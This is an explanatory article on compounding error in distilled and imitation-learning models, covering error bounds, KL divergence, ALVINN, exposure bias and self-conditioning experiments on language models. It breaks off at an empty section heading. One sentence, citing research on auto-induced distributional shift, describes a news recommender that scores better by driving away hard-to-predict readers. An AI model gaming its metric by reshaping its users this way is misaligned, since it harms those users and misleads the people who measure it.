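# Compounding error in distilled models that leave the states their overseer has labelled

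## What does it mean for a model to leave its overseer's labelled data?

Many machine learning models learn a task by adjusting their behaviour to fit examples or judgements from somebody who can already do it. Compounding error is a weakness of this kind of learning in tasks that take many steps. One mistake puts the model in a situation its examples did not cover, where further mistakes are more likely, and each can take it further from those examples. Researchers first ran into the problem with robots and self-driving vehicles, and later with language models, which write a text piece by piece and build on whatever they have already written.

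Suppose a small language model has learned arithmetic from a larger model's worked solutions. A user asks it what eight pens cost at 3 euros each, in a shop that takes 2 euros off any order above 20 euros. The larger model would write that 8 × 3 = 24, that 24 is above 20, and that the answer is 22. The small model writes 8 × 3 = 18. The larger model practically never makes that mistake, so its solutions contain no wrong intermediate products and no attempts to correct one. Each step in them relies on the previous line being true. The small model has learned to work the same way, so it writes that 18 is below 20, that no discount applies, and that the answer is 18. Its multiplication error has also made it miss the discount, which it would probably have applied if it had multiplied correctly.

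*On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar real case. A small model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A larger model that answers the question correctly then scored this attempt word by word. It penalized the phrases that had led to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

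### The terms

The *overseer* supplies the labels from which another model, the *learner*, learns. In the pens example, the larger model is the overseer and the small model is the learner. An overseer can also be a human, a human assisted by models, or a model that scores outputs in place of humans. When the overseer is a model that shows or predicts answers, it is usually called a *teacher*, and the learner is called a *student*.

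A *state* is the situation in which the learner must choose. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus the part of the response written so far (the prefix). The model then chooses the next *token*, which is a word or fragment of a word. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and tokens, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run. The horizon is a few dozen tokens for a short answer and many thousands for a long chain of reasoning.

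The *labelled distribution* is the set of states the overseer has labelled, together with how often each one appears in the labelled data. In the pens example, the student left this distribution in the middle of its own answer, even though the question may have been ordinary.

The definition should include frequencies because coverage is a matter of degree. A language model that samples its words gives almost every continuation some tiny probability, so the teacher too would write 8 × 3 = 18, though very rarely. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) express the gap as the ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the student reaches some state in one run out of 50 and the teacher in one out of 10,000, the ratio is 200, and the state is 200 times as common in use as in training.

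A *policy* is the rule by which a model picks an action in each state. Training is *on-policy* when the current student reached the states in the training data, and *off-policy* otherwise. Thinking Machines compare off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are superb but whose positions a novice will rarely face. Song and Zheng also count responses from an earlier version of the student as off-policy, and they point out that a teacher who scores these old responses again refreshes the labels but not the states.

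Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the difference a precise form. Write π for the learner's policy and π* for the overseer's. Let d(π) be the distribution of states that a policy visits, averaged over the T steps of a run, and let ℓ(s, π) be the learner's loss in state s, for example 1 where it departs from the overseer's choice and 0 where it agrees. Then:

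- Ordinary supervised training minimises the average of ℓ(s, π) over states drawn from d(π*).
- Performance in use depends on the average of ℓ(s, π) over states drawn from d(π).

Changing the learner's policy affects the training average only through the loss, but it affects the average in use through both the loss and the states the learner reaches. Most guarantees in statistical learning assume that the inputs do not depend on the learner's outputs, which is false in use. The usual safety check, which tests the learner on teacher solutions held back from training, has the same flaw because it only estimates the training average again. Spencer and colleagues note that practitioners have often seen learners with good held-out scores behave dramatically worse once they run on their own, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

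### An early case on the road

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network learned from 1,200 simulated road images and could follow a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted it to learn from a human driver instead, but he expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

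A good driver does not provide such examples, because the driver keeps to the centre and the camera never records the view from the verge with the right steering command attached. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used software to create the missing states. The software turned each camera image into 14 more, showing the view as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. It labelled each altered image with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point ahead at which the human had been aiming. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could drive the road on its own.

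Pomerleau calculated the labels for those extra states geometrically instead of getting them from the human driver. This works because there is a formula for the correct steering angle of a displaced van. No such formula gives the right next line after the mistake "8 × 3 = 18", so for language models a person or another system has to supply it. Pomerleau also had to allow for the driver's mistakes. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he replaced some stored examples at random so that moments when the driver had briefly steered wrong would not build up in the training set.

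### Shift that the learner causes and shift that it does not

ALVINN had another kind of problem on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it had trained in, but swerved from side to side when Pomerleau sent it back the other way, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left. The inputs changed because a person turned the van round, and they would have changed whoever was driving.

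Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* only for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. If a program that predicts car crashes is trained on summer data and winter brings snow, its inputs shift, but the program did not cause the shift. Their main concern is with algorithms that benefit from the changes they cause, such as a news recommender that scores better once it has driven away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. *Learner-induced distribution shift*, the gap between the labelled states and those the learner reaches by its own actions, can arise purely as a by-product of error, as when a student model multiplies wrongly and gains nothing by it.

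The two kinds of shift need different remedies. A perfect copy of the overseer would still encounter snow, and the overseer may be no better prepared for it. Learner-induced shift would vanish with a perfect copy, which would visit every state exactly as often as the overseer. A developer can gather winter data once, but each round of training changes the states that an imperfect student goes on to reach, so data gathered for one round may not cover the next. In practice, the two kinds mix. An unusual question from a user makes a mistake more likely, and the mistake then leads the student to an even more unusual state.

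Learner-induced shift can also reinforce itself. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose inputs include its own previous action. In the demonstrations, a driver who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so the car learns to rely heavily on its previous action when deciding whether to brake. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. A language model is always exposed to this kind of feedback, because its own earlier tokens are part of every state.

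### How a student copies a teacher

*Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's behaviour, often to get much of a large model's ability out of a smaller one. It comes in two forms. In the first, which *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls black-box distillation, the teacher writes out solutions, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each token in them. This requires only the teacher's text. In the white-box form, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which provides far more information per position. For the model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, the full set of teacher probabilities would take about 26 gigabytes for each small batch of text. Training on sampled text in effect moves the student towards the same probabilities, but with more noise. Either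 form can train the student entirely on prefixes that the teacher wrote.

Matching probabilities requires a measure of mismatch, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over tokens c,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · ln( P(c) / Q(c) ).

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero only when they agree, and it changes when they are swapped. When P is the teacher and Q is the student, it is called the *forward KL*, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. Swapping them gives the *reverse KL*, which weights each token by the student's probability. Suppose a teacher starts its solutions with "First" or "Multiply" about equally often, and almost never with "Divide", which would be a mistake. Here is how two imperfect students compare.

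| | "First" | "Multiply" | "Divide" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student that spreads its bets | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that commits | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability across tokens. The student that commits to "First" gives "Multiply" a probability of only 0.01, although the teacher uses it about half the time. That term adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or 1.91, to the committed student's forward KL, and the negative term for "First" then reduces the total. Reverse KL is lower for the committed student, because the other student gives a probability of 0.30 to a token that the teacher gives only 0.01, which adds 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01), or 1.02.

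A student with enough capacity to match the teacher exactly would score zero on both measures. For a smaller student, the choice of measure matters and directly affects compounding error. In this example, the student with the lower forward KL starts nearly a third of its solutions with a wrong step, which puts it in states the teacher rarely visits. Minimizing reverse KL leads to fewer of these wrong first steps but less varied solutions. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) found that the better choice depends on the task.

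When the student and teacher are compared token by token, the choice of KL is separate from the choice of whose text to train on. Agarwal and colleagues make the two choices independently, with one number setting the share of the training text that the student writes. When whole responses are compared, the choice of KL also determines whose text is needed. The forward KL averages over the teacher's responses and the reverse KL over the student's, so Gu and colleagues, who minimise the reverse KL of whole responses, need text from the student.

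### Three settings and two questions

In teacher-student distillation, the overseer is a model that can label text in bulk. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that developers of the most capable models increasingly train several specialists from a shared starting point, then distil them into a single student.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The labelled states are the texts that people judged, and as the language model trains, it can start to produce texts quite unlike them.

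In *iterated amplification*, a human answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, the model learns to imitate the human and those copies working together, and the process repeats with copies of the improved model. Because the model is part of its own overseer, an error from one round of imitation can enter the labels for the next.

In all three, the natural response to unlabelled states is to ask the overseer about the states the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many driving and robotics tasks, where a human would have to supply split-second corrections without being in control of the machine. A teacher model can label the student's text in a single pass, but this requires a teacher good enough to provide useful labels.

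The overseer's labels on those unfamiliar states may also be wrong. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model competition mathematics problems. It solved 61% of them when it started from the beginning, but 29% when it had to continue from the first half of its student's attempt. The experiment does not separate the effect of the student's writing from the difficulty of continuing a long text.

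## How fast can errors grow once the learner is on its own?

In the worst case, the extra loss from a learner's mistakes grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell proved this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for learners that train only on the states their overseer visits. Researchers have since argued about how often the worst case occurs.

Suppose each step of a task costs something between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the total cost that a policy π pays on average over T steps. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the overseer's states: the probability that it departs from the overseer's choice, averaged over all the steps of the overseer's runs. In the form that Ross and colleagues give it, the theorem is

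J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π* is the overseer's policy. If a mistake cost one step and had no effect on the next, the last term would be Tε, which Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes as what one would hope for. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, Tε is one bad step and T²ε is a hundred, which is all of them.

### Why the square

The proof is easiest to follow when the overseer always makes the same choice in the same state. If the learner and the overseer start the same task and face the same random events, they pass through identical states until they first disagree. The overseer visits those states, so the learner's error rate there is known. The error rates at each step, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, average to ε, so they add up to Tε. The chance that the two have disagreed by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which cannot exceed Tε.

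Once the learner diverges from the overseer, the training data no longer constrains it, so Ross and Bagnell assume the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at any single step is then at most Tε, so the total over T steps is at most T²ε. T is squared because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and each mistake can affect up to T steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more concrete version. In it, the learner errs with probability ε at each step until its first error, then fails at every step after that. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the learner loses the T−t+1 steps from there to the end. With ε at 1%, it loses about half a step on average in a run of 10, and 37 steps in a run of 100. The growth cannot stay quadratic indefinitely, because the learner can lose at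 most T steps in a run of T.

### Tasks that reach the bound

Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow this way on some tasks. In an example they take from Ross and Bagnell, the learner's total cost is (1−εT)J(π*) + T²ε. That formula fits a learner that makes all its mistakes at the first step. Suppose the horizon T is 100 and the average error rate ε is 0.1%. If the learner makes no mistakes in the other 99 steps, it must get the first one wrong in one run out of ten. Each of those runs has the full cost of 100, so if the overseer's cost is zero, the learner's average extra cost is 10, which matches T²ε = 100² × 0.001. A developer who looked only at the average error rate would see a learner that was right 99.9% of the time.

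Two small tasks, which *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls Cliff and Loop, illustrate the same point without the arithmetic. In Cliff, one wrong action puts the learner in a state it cannot leave. In Loop, the learner can enter a state that appears in no demonstration and keep making errors there until the end. Loop is more hopeful because an overseer could tell the learner what to do in the unfamiliar state.

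Bagnell suggests that T can be read as an effective horizon, roughly how long any one mistake can keep doing damage, rather than the literal number of decisions. A driver who drifts slightly and corrects within two seconds has a short effective horizon, even on a long journey.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example of a task that never ends, in which later rewards count for less. Only the first choice matters, because it leads permanently to either a rewarding state or a penalised one. The overseer picks the rewarding state 90% of the time and the learner 85%. If each reward counts for 99% of the one before, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the first state makes up 1% of the overseer's discounted time. Averaged over that time, the difference of 5 percentage points is only 0.05 points, but it lowers the learner's expected total reward by 9.9 units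 from the overseer's 79.2.

### A student that can recover by accident

The cliff and lost-learner examples are extreme because the learner never recovers. Ross and colleagues also report a milder example, which Kääriäinen published in 2006. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item and errs with probability ε, but in use it sees its own previous output instead.

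Writing "odd, even, odd, even" is a task of this kind. A student that slips writes the same word twice. From then on it alternates perfectly but out of phase, so every word is wrong until a second slip happens to put it right. It is wrong at step t whenever it has slipped an odd number of times, which has probability [1 − (1−2ε)^t]/2. Adding this up over all the steps gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

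T/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

The table below gives the expected number of wrong steps at an error rate of 1%. The last column is T²ε, capped at T.

| Steps in the run | Errors do not carry over | Kääriäinen's sequence | Lost for good after one slip | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 901.0 | 1,000 |

Increasing the run from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of mistakes in Kääriäinen's example by about 55. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies them by only about 17, because by then the student has almost certainly slipped several times and is right only about half the time. The growth is therefore quadratic only early on, while a run is still more likely than not to contain no slips, which is also where a developer would want to operate.

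Some tasks are scored only on the final result, such as whether a robot ends up holding the object or whether the answer to the pens problem is 22. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the Ross–Bagnell proof to these tasks. When actions have predictable effects, the failure rate is at most Tε, because a run can fail only once. This bound grows with T rather than T², but long runs can still fail often. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, 63% of 100-step runs fail.

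### A student with zero loss that almost always fails

*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a student that has zero loss on its training states but almost never produces a valid sequence. Yet when ε is zero, T²ε is also zero, and the learner should do as well as its overseer.

The student is a *diffusion language model*, which starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order. An ordinary language model writes from left to right. The constructed language has two letters, a and b, and a text of length n is valid only if it is all a's or all b's. Each training state is a valid text with either each letter blanked out with probability one half or every letter blanked out. The student learns the right answer in all of these states. If the text contains an a, the student fills the remaining blanks with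 a's, and likewise for b. If the text is all blanks, it gives a and b a probability of one half each at every blank, which is correct because the two valid texts are equally common.

When the student then has to write a text, it starts with only blanks and fills in about half of them. It chooses each letter separately, so it nearly always produces a mixture of a's and b's. No training state contains such a mixture, so the student may do anything there. Sun and colleagues show that the chance of a valid text of n letters is at most 2 × (3/4)^n. That bound is 0.6% for 20 letters and about one in a million for 50.

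This case does not contradict the theorem, which requires the error rate on states that the overseer reaches when it does the task itself. The training states here are finished texts with letters removed, which nobody reached by writing. A teacher that filled in blanks by the same procedure would also produce mixtures, so this way of writing causes problems even if the student imitates the teacher perfectly. Left-to-right models do not have this particular gap, because the prefixes of a teacher's text are exactly the states it passed through while writing. The gap seems to matter in practice for diffusion models. Sun and colleagues found that a student of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote worse text after training on a billion of the teacher's tokens than after 300 million.

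### How much the learner could know

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given and does not establish how low a learner could get it. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case task, a single demonstration is enough to copy the overseer perfectly. The task therefore shows how badly a learner with a certain error rate may do, but not that a sensible learner would have that error rate.

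*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, for one broad class of tasks, every algorithm falls short of the overseer by an amount of order S·T²/N in the worst case, where S is the number of possible states, T is the number of steps in the task and N is the number of demonstrations. In these tasks the right action may change from step to step, and the learner does not know how actions change the state. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that at each step the learner has a chance of about S/N of meeting a state for which it has never seen the overseer's action. The chance that it has gone wrong somewhere by step t is therefore about S·t/N, and summing this over all T steps gives a shortfall of order S·T²/N. If the task becomes twice as long, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same.

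In these tasks, the learner has no way back to the states its overseer has labelled. If it knows how its actions change the state, it can plan a return. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this knowledge reduces the growth in error from T² to T^1.5, and that no method can do better in general. A language model writing plain text has this knowledge, since its next state is just the old text plus one token. But there are so many possible texts that a bound proportional to the number of states gives little information about the model's error.

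A learner can also avoid quadratic error growth by practising. Swamy and colleagues analyse methods in which the learner runs on its own while a second model, the discriminator, searches for any feature that differs on average between the learner's runs and the overseer's. A learner at the foot of the cliff is easy to detect this way because the overseer is never there. If the remaining difference is ε per step, the learner's total loss over T steps exceeds the overseer's by at most an amount proportional to Tε, and the overseer never has to answer a question. However, this ε is harder to reduce than an error rate on demonstrations because it already includes the consequences of the learner's mistakes.

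### When plain imitation does not depend on the horizon

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra challenged this whole account by proving that a learner can need the same number of demonstrations whatever the horizon, even if it only copies them and never practises or asks the overseer anything further. The result depends on several conditions, and most of the disagreement about compounding error is about whether they hold.

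One condition is that the training objective is the *log loss*. For each demonstrated action, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave it. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add, and the log loss summed over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives the whole run. Minimising it means looking for the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. Language models already train this way when they learn to predict the next token of a teacher's text.

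The learner must also be capable of matching the overseer exactly. In the usual term, the problem is *realizable*: the overseer's policy is one of those the learner could end up with. To see what this buys, suppose again that all the policies are deterministic and that there are M of them to choose from. Take a candidate that would disagree with the overseer somewhere in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it nonetheless matches all n demonstrations from start to finish is (1−p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The overseer's own policy always matches, so training will find at least one perfect match. With probability 1−δ, every candidate that matches perfectly has

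p ≤ ln(M/δ)/n.

For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ of 1%, p is at most 0.18%. The formula does not include the horizon. If the learner disagrees with the overseer in 0.18% of runs, then by the side-by-side argument 99.82% of its own runs are identical to the overseer's, regardless of length.

This also requires that M not grow with the horizon T. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step meets this condition. If a learner has a separate rule for each step, the number of possible combinations of rules multiplies with every step, so ln M grows in proportion to T. The worst-case tasks in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* involve a separate rule for each step, so the two results are consistent.

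Finally, the total reward for a run must stay within a fixed range R, however long the run is. The learner's shortfall is then at most about R × p. A task that ends in success or failure has R = 1. If each step can instead lose up to 1 unit of reward, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon, which is still much slower than quadratic growth.

Foster, Block and Misra also cover overseers that choose at random, as a teacher model does when it samples its words. Their guarantee for these overseers doesn't depend on the horizon either, but the shortfall may shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. In their experiments on two control tasks, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in one of them, an Atari game, it fell slightly.

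These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas Foster, Block and Misra hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration contains more labelled steps. If the learner goes wrong in 0.18% of runs, and disagrees at only one step in each of those, its error rate per step is 0.18% divided by T. Substituting this rate for ε in T²ε cancels one factor of T, and capping the total reward removes the other.

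The saving comes partly from counting demonstrations rather than steps, since a demonstration of 1,000 steps takes an overseer more work than one of 10. Still, an error rate of 1% per step would be alarming in a long task, and a developer should now ask whether more demonstrations would lower that rate in proportion to the task's length.

### When agreement is never exact

The argument relies on runs in which the learner agrees with the overseer at every step. A robot that sets a steering angle or a joint torque has no such runs, because its output will differ from the overseer's in some decimal place. Its error rate in Ross and Bagnell's sense is therefore close to 100%, and T²ε is useless as a bound. One has to instead measure how far the learner's actions are from the overseer's, and that distance can grow during a run even if it starts small.

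Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away quickly, with an overseer whose policy is smooth and deterministic. They proved that even in these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. If a deviation of one millimetre grows exponentially, by 10% at each step, it is still under 3 millimetres after 10 steps but nearly 14 metres after 100.

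As with ALVINN, the demonstrations hardly show how to correct a displacement. An imitator that guesses the correction wrong can push itself further off course with every step, even in a system that would have settled down if left alone. The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, so a better training objective is not enough to avoid it.

The imitator can get around the theorem, however, by using a policy that is not smooth, that remembers earlier states, or that randomises differently in different places. Simchowitz and colleagues think this helps explain why roboticists have adopted methods that commit to a short sequence of actions at once or generate actions by diffusion. The theorem also does not apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted camera images achieved.

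### When the student cannot match the overseer

Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so exact agreement is possible. Realizability is more doubtful, particularly when the student is smaller than the teacher. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives other reasons why it fails. The expert may see things or move in ways that the learner cannot, as when a robot copies a human whose limbs work differently. Bagnell considers realizability far too strict an assumption in general.

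Suppose a student is too small to store all the multiplication facts, so it gets one product in a hundred wrong however many worked solutions it sees. Its error rate no longer falls as the solutions get longer, and its mistakes can grow as in the table above.

Something like this may have happened in a racing game that Bagnell describes. A linear model learned to steer from a person's play, and it fell off the track three or four times a lap. Its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors, so it had not just memorised the examples, and no amount of extra data stopped the falls. But a linear model could do the task, since the same kind of model hardly ever fell once it trained on states it had reached itself. The most likely explanation is that a linear model could not copy the person exactly, and that training on the person's states left the remaining errors where they did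 the most harm.

In 2025 Rohatgi and colleagues studied next-token prediction under *misspecification*, when no available student matches the teacher. They therefore compared the trained student with the best available one, measuring how far the distribution of each student's complete texts lies from the teacher's. The trained student's distance can be up to C times the best student's, and for next-token prediction C grows with the length of the text. They also gave a more robust version for which C grows roughly in proportion to length, and proved that no objective of the next-token type can do better in general.

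The log loss itself contributes to the problem because it can favour a mediocre student over a nearly perfect one. If a teacher uses a certain rare symbol in one solution out of 1,000, one student might copy the teacher perfectly except that it gives the symbol a probability of zero, while another is mediocre throughout but gives every token at least a small probability. Once the symbol appears in the training data, the first student's log loss is infinite, so training favours the second, even though the first would have written 999 solutions out of 1,000 just as the teacher does. This is the same tendency of the forward KL to favour spreading probability widely, and it matters more in longer texts because they have more places for something rare to appear.

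Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a learner could in principle keep C constant by comparing students on complete texts. But under a standard hardness assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can bring C close to a constant, even for a simple class of language models.

These are worst-case results, and they seem at odds with experience. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) observes that large language models perform well even though they learn by next-token prediction from human writing, which they probably cannot represent exactly. It therefore looks for structure in the tasks that would make imitation easier than the worst case. Another possible explanation is that errors do accumulate in practice, but slowly enough to be easy to miss at the lengths people have tried.

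## Do language models show this growth in practice?

In controlled tests, language models make more mistakes once their context contains their own earlier mistakes. They also correct many mistakes, and they now finish some tasks so long that most of their mistakes cannot have been fatal to the task. But much of the public debate began with a simpler argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

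### The argument that long answers are doomed

In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let ε be the probability that a token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of T tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1−ε)^T.

If ε is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that generate one token at a time are "doomed" without a major redesign.

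LeCun's formula does not describe the growth in the T²ε bound. It assumes a constant error rate and ignores what happens after the first error. Two models with the same error rate up to the first mistake therefore have the same chance of a flawless answer, even if one makes many more mistakes afterwards and the other returns to its usual error rate. The formula is pessimistic because it counts any answer with an error as a failure.

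It also seems to assume that errors are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how much this can matter with two steps that each succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time. If both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, both succeed half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, they never both succeed. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

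However, the argument does not require the steps to be independent. Let ε_t be the chance that step t spoils the answer, given that no earlier step has. The probability of a correct answer is then the product of (1−ε_t) over all steps, even if the steps depend on one another. As the number of steps grows, this product shrinks towards zero if ε_t stays above some fixed positive level, but not if ε_t falls fast enough.

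Whether errors are permanent matters more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether a model that includes recovery from errors better describes real systems, especially those with a program checking their work. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that a language model reasoning in writing can write a wrong estimate and then correct it. LeCun's definition allows for this, since a wrong line that the model can still correct doesn't rule out a correct answer. But ε is then the rate of mistakes the model never corrects, which may be far lower than the rate of mistakes a reader would notice.

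*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the premise that all tokens matter equally. In its model, a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error, and the error rate on the rest falls towards zero as the context grows. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 950 are never wrong, the answer is right 61% of the time. If those 950 have an error rate of 0.1%, that drops to 23%. This reply to LeCun therefore works only if the error rate on ordinary tokens is almost zero.

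### Exposure bias

Language models train on correct text but in use have to continue their own, and researchers had worried about this mismatch for years. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*, which replaces a growing share of the correct words with the model's own guesses as training proceeds. The same year Ranzato and colleagues, who called the mismatch *exposure bias*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them.

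*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questioned whether the problem was serious. The mismatch made generated text somewhat worse, but the effect was limited and did not grow with prefix length. The models showed an ability to recover, which may have offset the harm.

By contrast, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analysed text generation as imitation learning in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* and found that errors do accumulate and that this lowers the quality of the text. They also examined why *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, fails to capture the accumulation. Perplexity is usually calculated on text that people wrote, so it has the same flaw as testing a student on held-out teacher solutions.

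It is hard to tell from these results alone which view is right. Ordinary prose has no single correct next word, so researchers have to choose a proxy for quality, and the answer may depend on which one they choose.

### A task in which every step has a right answer

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty with a long but very simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn it receives one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

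The first models tested came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall below 50%. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when each was a separate task, so much of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total.

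Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained more wrong answers. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

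Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but size did not eliminate self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues its own history as it would continue worked examples in a prompt. If so, self-conditioning is partly faithful imitation, since a page of human writing with many wrong sums is more likely than most to contain another. More training text of the same kind would not necessarily remove it.

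Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that such training rewards success on the task instead of a likely continuation of the text. Another is that the test removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, but showing them only their most recent turns helped.

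These remedies keep the model from seeing old errors, which is enough when the errors exist only in the text. But an agent's errors can also change its environment, as when it deletes the wrong file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from altered histories with no environment behind them. As its title indicates, it found that removing the record of a mistake does harm if the consequences remain.

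Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while being right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six. With written reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition. The formula that predicts failure on long answers at a 1% error rate also predicts that reducing the rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

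A running sum is very different from real work, so Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They consider these figures rough because whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of judgement.

### Do errors cluster in an agent's run?

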